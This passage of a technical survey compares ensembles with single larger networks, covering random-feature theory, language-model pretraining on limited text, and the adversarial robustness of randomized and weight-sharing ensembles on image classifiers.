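Ruben, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch from Random Feature Ensembles*, divided a fixed number of features evenly among K such models. Each model trains independently on the same data, and the ensemble averages their predictions. Its expected squared error is:

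error = bias² + variance / K

Variance is the error due to the random draw of features, and bias is the error left after averaging over every possible draw. Averaging several models reduces only the variance. Widening a single model also reduces the variance, and it can reduce the bias. Suppose a model with 1,000 features has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.08. Averaging two such models lowers the error from 0.18 to 0.14. If a single model with 2,000 features has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.04, its error is 0.12.

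Ruben and colleagues prove that when λ is set to its best value for each option, the single model always has the lowest error, and each further split raises the error. The proof treats the random features as Gaussian, an approximation that matched their simulations well.

The condition on λ matters because splitting can partly make up for a badly chosen penalty. In a test on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 1,024 features in total, ensembles came close to the lowest error over a wider range of λ than the single model did. For linear models like these, Ruben and colleagues call any benefit of an ensemble at fixed size "a pathology of over-fitting".

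How much a split raises the error depends on the amount of data. When each member has many more features than there are training examples, the error depends mainly on the total number of features, M, so splitting them raises it very little. When examples outnumber features, each small member is too narrow to fit the target. In the scaling law that Ruben and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 for this second case, the error falls as M^−0.10 if all growth in M goes into one model's width, but only as M^−0.05 if the number of members and their width grow at the same rate.

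They then tested real networks, keeping the total number of parameters fixed. On CIFAR-10 they used a small convolutional network with about 350,000 parameters and a ResNet-18 with about 30 million. When they tuned both the weight decay and how strongly the networks learn new features, accuracy fell with each increase in the number of members. The only exception came when they tuned just the weight decay, and three small networks beat two at one setting. Transformers trained for 5,000 steps on web text, without repeating any of it, also did worse as the parameters were split among more members.

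### When the two options make the same predictions

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study the case where splitting does the least harm. Each member has more features than there are training examples and no ridge penalty, so it fits the training data exactly. They prove that the average of infinitely many such members makes the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model.

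This is because, above this threshold, widening a model no longer changes its average prediction over random draws, so its bias stays the same and only its variance can fall. Making a model k times wider divides its variance by about k, and so does averaging k models. With a finite budget, the ensemble and the single model are close but not identical. With a small ridge penalty λ, the gap between an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to λ.

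This result needs weaker assumptions about the features than the proof by Ruben and colleagues. The features must not take extreme values too often, and they must be varied enough to fit any labels. They need not be Gaussian or independent of one another across inputs.

Dern and colleagues also trained fully connected networks to predict California house prices from 12,000 examples. Ensembles of three-layer networks, each 256 units wide, had nearly the same test error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. The experiment is small, but its result fits the theory, which predicts a tie in this case.

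### Several small language models on a fixed text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found a case where an ensemble outperforms a larger single network. They note that the compute used to train language models grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. To simulate a future shortage of text, they limited training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute.

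With the usual weight decay of 0.1, neither repeating the text nor enlarging the model helped for long. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the lowest loss was 3.75. Raising the weight decay to as much as 3.2 fixed this. Loss then fell steadily with size, along a curve that levels off at 3.43. Kim and colleagues compared that limit with the limits for ensembles of independently trained models, whose logits they averaged:

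| What grows without limit | Loss it approaches |
|---|---|
| The size of one model | 3.43 |
| The number of 300-million-parameter models, with settings tuned for one model | 3.34 |
| The number of 300-million-parameter models, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Both the number of models and their size | 3.17 |

The ensemble's advantage does not depend on these extrapolations. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already had a lower loss than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Repeating the runs with other random seeds changed that estimate by at most 0.02. By the fitted curves, two 300-million-parameter models have a loss of about 3.46, compared with 3.51 for one 600-million-parameter model.

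Splitting the budget helps only if the members are large enough, since ensembles of 150-million-parameter models levelled off above 3.43. The single-model curve may also be too pessimistic, because it rests on four sizes and the largest model had only 16 layers, compared with 24 for the next largest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this unusual shape but doubt that it matters much.

They tuned the weight decay carefully, so poor regularisation, the explanation the random-feature theorem would suggest, does not account for the ensemble's advantage. They favour the explanation that text contains many different patterns that predict the next token equally well. A single model tends to learn only a few of them, while independently trained models learn different ones. Random-feature models cannot show this effect because they learn no features.

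Ensemble members also needed different settings from a single model. The best ensembles usually had members trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay. This made each member overfit more, but averaging offset much of the harm.

In an early experiment, joint training lost nearly all of the benefit of using several models. Kim and colleagues trained ten models together on the loss of their combined output, and the result was only 0.02 better than a single model. Three independently trained models gained more than 0.14. Under adversarial attack in 2018, however, joint training did much better than independent training.

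### More passes, more members or more width

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, studied how ensembling changes the effect of repeated passes through the training data. They trained language models for up to 40 passes through 100 million tokens of web text. An ensemble of four models with 85 million parameters each had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than a single model of the same total size and twice the width, which means the ensemble typically gave the correct token about 17% higher probability. Across six member sizes, ensembles of four had losses 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than wider or deeper single models.

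The single models used early stopping but no weight decay. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, tuning the weight decay lowered the best single-model loss by almost 0.3, which is more than the ensemble's lead here. Tuning would probably help the ensemble's members too, so the ensemble might still lead, but it is uncertain by how much.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon explain the lead with a random-feature model that trains by many passes through the same examples. Its error has two parts:

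ensemble error = shared error + (individual error − shared error) / E

All E members share part of their error because they learn from the same data. The rest differs between members and, in the case analysed, grows with the square root of training time. Averaging reduces this growing part, so an ensemble can train for longer before its error starts to rise. The language models behaved similarly. By the fitted trend, an ensemble of four reached its lowest loss after about 45% more passes over the data than a single model.

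The theory does not always favour the ensemble, however. In simulations with 256 training examples, Yang, Miao and Bordelon started with a model of 128 features and compared widening it with adding more models as compute increased. Widening was better on a small budget, but adding models was better on a large one if no single model could have more than 256 features. When they raised that limit, a single model with 4,096 features beat ensembles of up to 32 models with 256 features each, even though the largest of these ensembles had twice as many features in total.

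The limit of 256 puts the single model at a disadvantage. A model with as many features as examples can only just fit its data, and such models overfit the most when trained for a long time. A much wider model avoids this problem without any averaging. Averaging 4,096-feature models lowered the error further, so a defender with enough compute would train wide models and average them.

### Language models at matched cost

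Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared pairs and triples of models with larger single models, using several public model families and small character-level models of their own. Unlike the two previous studies, they did not rely on heavy repetition. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, whether the two were matched on total parameters and data or on training compute.

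The gap generally narrowed as the models grew. Averaging gives a loss lower than the members' mean loss by an amount called the "spread", which is the diversity that Jeffares and colleagues define. In the Pythia family, making the members ten times larger reduces the spread by about 27% and the part of each member's loss that better models could remove by about 36%. The benefit of averaging therefore shrinks more slowly than the benefit of enlarging the models.

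If both trends continue, ensembles must eventually win. Suppose that S members have N parameters each, and the single model has S × N parameters and trains on the same data. The ensemble has the lower loss when:

(1 − 1/S) · c / N^γ > (1 − 1/S^α) · a / N^α

The left side is the gain from averaging, the right side is the gain from size, and the constants a and c are fitted to the models. Since γ is smaller than α, the left side shrinks more slowly and exceeds the right side beyond some value of N.

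That value is hard to predict because the exponents are so close. For Pythia they are 0.138 and 0.191, so a 10% error in the ratio of a to c would change the predicted crossover by a factor of about six. The prediction is better evidence that the ensemble's disadvantage shrinks with scale than of the scale at which it disappears.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried a diversity penalty, which increased the spread at every model size but made the members worse by nearly as much, so the ensemble gained little. On specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, the spread was sometimes several times higher, and some ensembles beat the larger model.

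### Is adversarial training short of data?

Adversarial training usually makes many passes through a small set of images and is prone to robust overfitting. In both respects it resembles training a language model repeatedly on a fixed text. Ensembles may therefore help adversarially trained classifiers mainly because data are scarce. If so, their advantage should shrink as developers add generated images. None of the adversarial training studies discussed so far tested this hypothesis.

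Some of the earlier results are consistent with this. In the 2018 work, the wide single network overfitted late in training but the jointly trained pair did not, so the ensemble may have suppressed overfitting. Zhang and colleagues used a much shorter training schedule in 2022, and their jointly trained ensemble did not outperform the single network.

But an ensemble can lose even when data are scarce. Ruben and colleagues also trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and the single network won even without data augmentation or early stopping, once they had tuned the other settings. When an ensemble leads, a poorly regularised single network might therefore be as good an explanation as a shortage of images.

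The gain from joint training is even harder to explain with the hypothesis, because joint training brought almost no gain in the language experiments. A shortage of data could plausibly explain the 3 points that averaging independent networks added in 2018, but the 5 points from joint training probably need an explanation that involves the attack.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the advantage might shrink slowly. Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the best loss of each method fell at nearly the same rate. If those trends hold exactly, ten times as much text would reduce the ensemble's lead in loss by only about 40%. But their comparison allows models of unlimited size. With a fixed parameter budget, extra data would also leave each small member short of capacity, and the lead could disappear sooner.

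### What the theorems leave open

The random-feature theorems cannot settle the question for adversarial robustness, because they concern average error on unaltered inputs, while a defender cares about the worst input within the perturbation limit. Two models can be almost equally accurate on average and still differ at the few points an attacker would look for. The exact result of Dern and colleagues does carry over in one respect, because if an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model give the same output everywhere, they also have the same adversarial examples. But that result holds for training on a fixed set of examples, whereas adversarial training keeps generating new ones against the current model.

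The theorems also assume that members train independently. Training random-feature models jointly on the loss of their average is the same as training the single large model, apart from a rescaling of λ, because the average of K weighted sums is itself one weighted sum over all the features. The theorem of Ruben and colleagues then implies that joint training beats independent training, as it did under attack in 2018. If a jointly trained pair beats one larger network, the advantage must come from something the random-feature model leaves out, such as how real networks learn their features.

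It is also unclear which side of the theory's main dividing line a robust network falls on. A Wide ResNet with 36.5 million parameters has about 730 for every CIFAR-10 training image, which would put it where splitting does little harm. But resisting attacks takes more capacity than fitting one label per image. By Bubeck and Sellke's measure, a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 takes about 154 million parameters, and even the 2018 pair had less than half that.

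An experiment could test the hypothesis by varying only the number of images. A developer would adversarially train a joint pair, an independent pair and one network of the same total size on the 50,000 real images, then add 1 million, 10 million and 100 million generated ones. Each option would need its own weight decay and stopping point, since the best settings for an ensemble differ from those for a single model. If the hypothesis is right, both pairs should do worse relative to the single network as images are added. If only the independent pair does, scarce data cannot be the main reason joint training helps.

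## Can a defender get an ensemble's robustness without running every member?

A defender can keep several networks in memory but run only one, chosen at random, on each input. A prediction then takes no more computation than with a single network, although memory still grows with the number of members. On CIFAR-10, Dbouk and Shanbhag found in 2023 that choosing at random among four small networks was about 3 points more robust than using one of them, and about as robust as running all four. An earlier version of the method had appeared to gain far more, but a better attack removed the whole gain.

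### What the random draw hides

The usual assumption is that the attacker knows every member's weights and its chance of being drawn, but not which member the defender will draw. The attacker must therefore commit to one perturbation beforehand. If the defender draws member i with probability αᵢ, the ensemble's risk is:

risk = the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of the sum of αᵢ over the members that misclassify x + δ ]

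The risk is the expected error rate under the best attack, so robust accuracy is one minus the risk. A perturbation that fools only one of two members equally likely to be chosen succeeds half the time.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a small example in which choosing a classifier at random helps. The inputs are points on a line, and the attacker can move each by at most 1. Half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to the negative class. The rest are split equally between −1 and 1 and belong to the positive class. One classifier answers "positive" only below −0.5, and the other only above 0.5. The attacker can make either one wrong on every input. But moving a point left from 0 fools only the first classifier, and moving it right fools only the second. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the classifier, attacks on those points succeed half the time,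 and the error rate under attack falls from 100% to 75%.

For any two members, the images fall into five groups. The shares below are invented:

| What the attacker can do | Share of images | Error rate with equal draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fool both members with one perturbation | 40% | 100% |
| Fool either member, but not both at once | 10% | 50% |
| Fool only member 1 | 3% | 50% |
| Fool only member 2 | 7% | 50% |
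| Fool neither | 40% | 0% |

Used alone, member 1 has a risk of 53% and member 2 a risk of 57%. Drawing them equally gives 50%, which is 3 points better than member 1. Writing η₁ and η₂ for the two risks and s for the share in the second row, the risk with equal draws is:

( η₁ + η₂ − s ) / 2

Equal draws give a lower risk than the better member only if s is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. Here s is 10% and the difference is 4 points, so randomising helps. If the attacker could fool member 2 but not member 1 on 17% of images instead of 7%, the difference would be 14 points. Equal draws would then give a risk of 55%, which is higher than member 1's, so the defender should use member 1 alone.

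Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that one of these two choices is always optimal for a pair. As the defender shifts probability from one member to the other, the risk changes linearly except at one half, where the attacker switches targets on the images in the second row. The risk must therefore be lowest either at one half or when one member has all the probability. With three members, there are ten combinations to check. For larger ensembles, their algorithm repeatedly attacks the ensemble and moves probability away from the members that make the most errors.

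### How low can the risk go?

Suppose there are M members, numbered from the lowest risk to the highest. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that no choice of probabilities can bring the ensemble's risk below:

the smallest value of ηₖ / k, for k from 1 to M

If four members have risks of 50%, 54%, 66% and 96%, dividing each risk by its position in that list gives 50%, 27%, 22% and 24%. The ensemble's risk cannot fall below the smallest of these, 22%. It would reach that limit only if the defender drew the first three members with equal probability and never drew the fourth, and if no perturbation could fool two of those three at once.

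Real networks fall far short of the limit because they share many weaknesses. Four adversarially trained ResNet-18s, each with a risk of 51% to 52%, could in principle form an ensemble with a risk of 13%, although the real minimum is higher because they misclassify 19% of clean images. The ensemble's measured risk was 48.6%.

The randomized ensemble's risk is also at most the average of its members' risks, weighted by their probabilities of being drawn. An attacker who saw which member was drawn before choosing a perturbation would succeed at that average rate, and an attacker who cannot see the draw can do no better. As shown earlier, averaged ensembles have no such guarantee.

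### The failure of boosted adversarial training

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made the first prominent attempt to build such an ensemble. They treat attack and defence as a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for each image it changes. In this game, no single classifier is the best reply to the best attack against it. They prove that a defender can improve on any single classifier by sometimes using a second one that is the best reply to the attack on the first.

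Their practical method, boosted adversarial training, approximates this pair:

1. Train one network adversarially.
2. Attack every training image through that network and save the results.
3. Train a second network on the saved images in the ordinary way.
4. For each prediction, run the first network with a probability of 80% and the second with a probability of 20%.

On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues reported that robust accuracy under a 100-step version of PGD rose from 42% for a single adversarially trained network to 55% for the pair, while clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 26% to 40%. When Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, repeated the method with ResNet-20 networks and the same kind of attack, robust accuracy rose from 45.7% to 61.1%.

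Simple arithmetic would have cast doubt on these results. An attacker can ignore the second network and attack only the first. Suppose the first then classifies 42% of images correctly, like the single network in the comparison, and the defender uses it 80% of the time. Even if the second network classifies every image correctly, the pair's accuracy is 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100%, or 53.6%, which is below the reported 55%. In the ResNet-20 experiment, the defender used the first network about 90% of the time, so the same calculation gives a maximum of 51.1%, 10 points below the measured figure. The test attack must have been weaker than attacking the first network alone.

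The attack failed because it followed the gradient of the members' average loss. Suppose the attacker can move an image up to a distance of 1 in any direction. Moving it 0.9 to the right fools one member, and moving it 0.9 upwards fools the other. The average gradient points diagonally, so a full step along it moves the image only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards. This fools neither member, so the measured accuracy is 100%, although a step to the right would have reduced it to 50%.

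*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already warned that attacking the average could be arbitrarily ineffective. Giving the attack more attempts does not solve the problem. The ResNet-20 pair kept 63.0% accuracy against the attack with ten random restarts and 61.1% without them, because a perturbation that raises the average loss further can still fool fewer members.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack, ARC, that targets the members one at a time. On each pass through the ensemble, ARC starts with the member that the defender uses most often, uses that member's gradients to estimate its nearest decision boundary, and builds a perturbation to cross it. ARC then adjusts the perturbation to fool each remaining member in turn, keeping an adjustment only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if the members are linear two-class classifiers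 that all classify the original input correctly, ARC finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists.

| Network | One network, PGD | Boosted pair, average-loss attack | Boosted pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WRN-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

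*Robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. The other rows are for CIFAR-10.*

Under ARC, every pair was 3 to 5 points less robust than one adversarially trained network. The best policy for the ResNet-20 pair was to use only the first network. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the sequential method MRBoost, independently broke the defence in the same year.

The condition for two members explains the failure. The second network had ordinary training on a fixed set of images, so an attacker can fool it on essentially every image, and its risk is 100%. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 has a risk of 48.3%, which is 51.7 points lower. The attacker can fool either member, but not both at once, on at most 48.3% of images, because the ResNet-18 resists attack on the rest. That share is smaller than the 51.7-point difference in risk, so randomising could not have helped this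 pair, however different the two networks were.

Training for diversity alone did not produce a robust randomised ensemble either. Dbouk and Shanbhag sampled with equal probability from three ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE, which teaches each member to resist images that mislead the others. The ensemble kept 43.4% accuracy under the average-loss attack but only 14.9% under ARC.

### Drawing from robust members

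The theory suggests using members that are roughly equally robust. The simplest way is to train each one adversarially from different random weights. BARRE instead trains them in sequence and recalculates the best probabilities for drawing each member every ten epochs. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared both methods with a single network and with randomly drawn members of an ensemble trained with MRBoost, a method designed for ensembles that run every member.

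| Network | FLOPs per prediction | One network | Independent members | MRBoost members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five members | 81 million | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, five members | 312 million | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, four members | 1.1 billion | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |

*Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of ARC, at a limit of 8/255. Each ensemble runs one member per prediction.*

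Most of the gain comes from independently trained members, which add 2.7 points for ResNet-18 and 3.8 for ResNet-20. BARRE adds another 0.3 to 1.6 points, but with four members and ten attack steps it takes about 2.3 times the training FLOPs, so a defender might reasonably use independently trained members.

The MRBoost results show that a weak member can lower accuracy when the defender draws one member at random. Its fifth MobileNetV1 kept only 33.4% accuracy when attacked alone, compared with 46.2% for its first. Drawing from all five with equal probability gave 48.05%, and dropping the fifth raised this to 48.91%.

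Running every member gives little more robustness than running one drawn at random. Four ResNet-18s trained with MRBoost reached 52.15% robust accuracy with all their outputs combined, while BARRE, which uses a random draw, reached 52.13% with a quarter of the FLOPs. The full ensemble was 1.5 points more accurate on clean images (85.07% against 83.54%). Combining outputs can correct individual members' mistakes, whereas a random draw only gives the average of their clean accuracies.

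Whether a randomised ensemble is better than a larger network depends on whether memory or compute is scarce. Four ResNet-18s have about 45 million parameters, nearly as many as a WRN-34-10. Zhang and colleagues measured 52.1% for that network under AutoAttack, with the same margin loss. The attacks differ, but the two classifiers seem about equally robust. The WRN-34-10 needs about twelve times as many FLOPs per prediction as the randomised ensemble, so the ensemble suits a device with spare memory and a slow processor. More training data could work even better on such a device, since a PreActResNet-18 trained on synthetic images was more robust than either classifier and needs no extra memory.

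### How secure are the BARRE figures?

Measured gains from randomising still depend on the attack. For the four ResNet-18s, three increasingly strong attacks gave:

| Attack | Independent members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the average loss | 54.50% | 54.52% |
| ARC | 52.42% | 53.62% |
| ARC, visiting members in random order | 51.43% | 52.13% |

The main results come from the last attack. A stronger one could lower them further, and probably nobody can be certain of having found the best attack. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* proves that finding it is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers, when the number of ensemble members grows with the dimension of the data. No known method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case. The proof does not rule out an efficient attack on just four networks.

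When each member is equally likely to be drawn, even a better attack cannot push an ensemble's robust accuracy below its members' average when each is attacked separately. That average is 48.6% for the independent members and 46.0% for BARRE, whose later members are weaker alone. If these individual scores are accurate, a better attack could remove nearly all of the independent ensemble's gain but could hardly make it worse than one network, while BARRE could end up almost 3 points worse than one network. This is another reason to prefer independent members when the measured difference is only 0.7 points.

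Using the strongest attack during training did not make BARRE more robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained a pair of ResNet-20s with ARC and found it more accurate on clean test images but much easier to attack than a pair trained with adaptive PGD. On training images, the ARC-trained pair was much more robust, so it had apparently overfitted to ARC's perturbations. They trained with PGD and kept ARC for the final test.

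All these figures also assume that the attacker gets one attempt. If a perturbation fools one of four equally likely members, it succeeds 25% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can also try different perturbations. In the invented two-member example, unlimited attempts would succeed on 60% of images, compared with 53% for the better member alone. Randomising therefore makes sense where the defender cares about the average number of errors, as with a camera that classifies each scene once. It could weaken a filter that an attacker has to get past only once.

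### Sharing one network instead of storing several

A defender who is short of both memory and compute needs an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, or one that exists only during training.

| Method | Networks stored for use | Networks run per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of k | k | k |
| Randomised ensemble of k | k | 1 |
| Several subnetworks in one (MIMO) | about 1 | about 1 |
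| One path from a larger training network (Ensemble-in-One) | 1 | 1 |
| Averaged weights | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture of k experts, one per input | k, plus a router | 1, plus the router |

A multi-input multi-output network (MIMO) takes several images at once and gives a separate prediction for each. During training, the images are different, so the network has to develop partly separate subnetworks to keep them apart. To classify one image, the defender feeds a copy into every input and averages the predictions. Only the first and last layers are larger than in a standard network, so a WRN-28-10 with three inputs and outputs would need about 14,000 parameters on top of the usual 36.5 million.

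Adversarial training is awkward to combine with this design. At test time, all three inputs contain the same perturbation, which the attacker chooses to fool the averaged prediction. If the developer attacks three different images during training, each subnetwork gets a separate perturbation, so the network trains against a different attack from the one used at test time. Using three copies of the same image would match the test-time attack but remove the pressure that keeps the subnetworks different. The subnetworks also share one network's capacity, and adversarial training already tends to need a lot of it. However, the prediction has an ordinary gradient, so AutoAttack can test it directly.

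*Ensemble-in-One* trains many overlapping networks and keeps only one. Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021) replace each of the 21 convolutional layers in a ResNet-20 with two copies and a random switch between them. Choosing one copy at each layer gives a complete network, called a path, and there are 2²¹ (about 2 million) paths. In each iteration, they draw three paths and train each on images altered to mislead the other two, as DVERGE does with separate networks. After this training, they extract one path, train it alone for another 40 epochs, and discard the rest.

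| Classifier | Networks run | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member of an eight-network DVERGE ensemble | 1 | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| One path from Ensemble-in-One | 1 | 52.4% | 3.4% |
| Full eight-network DVERGE ensemble | 8 | 57.9% | 10.7% |

*CIFAR-10, under 50-step PGD with five random starts. In the last row, the first figure is one that Cai and colleagues cite from Yang and colleagues, and the second is Yang and colleagues' average over three training runs.*

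At the smaller limit, one path comes within 6 points of the full DVERGE ensemble with an eighth of the computation. At 0.03, roughly the usual 8/255, it offers almost no defence. It does much better against transferred attacks, reaching 64.1% accuracy at that limit, about the same as the full ensemble. In the conference version of *Ensemble-in-One*, Cai, Ning and colleagues also emphasise black-box attacks when they compare the method with adversarial training. DVERGE took 11 hours to train three networks and about 50 to train eight, so sampling a few paths from one larger network could also save training time.

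The advantage over DVERGE disappears when both methods include adversarial training. Cai and colleagues suggest that learning robust features leaves the paths too little capacity to learn different fragile ones. This fits the earlier finding that DVERGE's diversity term lowered the robustness of an adversarially trained ensemble. More paths do not necessarily help. With three copies of each layer instead of two, white-box accuracy at 0.01 fell from 51.9% to 48.2%, probably because each path got less training.

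### Averaging weights

Weight averaging treats successive versions of one network as an ensemble. The developer trains a single network and keeps a running average of its weights:

θ̄ ← 0.999 θ̄ + 0.001 θ

With these values, the average mostly covers the last thousand or so updates. The finished classifier uses only θ̄, so it takes no more memory or computation than an ordinary network. Training needs memory for one extra copy of the weights.

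A single network with the averaged weights θ̄ behaves like an ensemble because small changes in the weights change the output almost linearly. If the versions being averaged have weights close enough to θ̄, the effects of their differences from it nearly cancel, so their mean output is nearly the output of the single network. This holds for attacked images as well as clean ones.

Averaging the members' weights into a single network does not work for independently trained networks. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x. Swapping the two units gives a second network with the same output. But averaging the two networks' weights unit by unit makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Independently trained networks can also have their units in different orders, even when they have learned the same features.

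Weight averaging can therefore supplement a single network but does not replace separate members. Versions from the same stretch of training probably share most of their weaknesses, so averaging them is unlikely to block attacks that separate members would resist. It may smooth out harmful changes late in training, though, and *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* proposes it for adversarial training. Averaging produces a single deterministic network, so its AutoAttack score can be compared directly with a larger network's. Because averaging needs almost no extra compute, a fair comparison would apply it to both the large network and every ensemble member.

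### Letting the input choose the network

In a mixture of experts, a small network called a router selects an expert to classify each input. This could make use of members that specialise, which a random draw cannot. But by changing the input, the attacker may also be able to change which expert the router selects.

In the two-member example, an attacker who could steer the router freely would need to fool only one of the experts, and attacks would succeed on 60% of images. The rate would be 50% if a member were drawn at random and 53% if member 1 were used alone. A router that is hard to fool would reduce the danger, so the developer should attack and train the router and experts as one system.

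*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses experts to defend against several types of perturbation at once. Adversarial training against one type may not protect a network against another, so there is more reason to train specialists than when every attack obeys the same ℓ∞ limit. Success against several types would not show that a mixture is the better use of compute under a single limit.

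Routing also makes robustness harder to test, because a hard choice between experts, as in the four-branch network of Huang, Bu and colleagues, has no gradient for an attack to follow. A better test would attack each expert separately, then search for input changes that both fool an expert and make the router select it.
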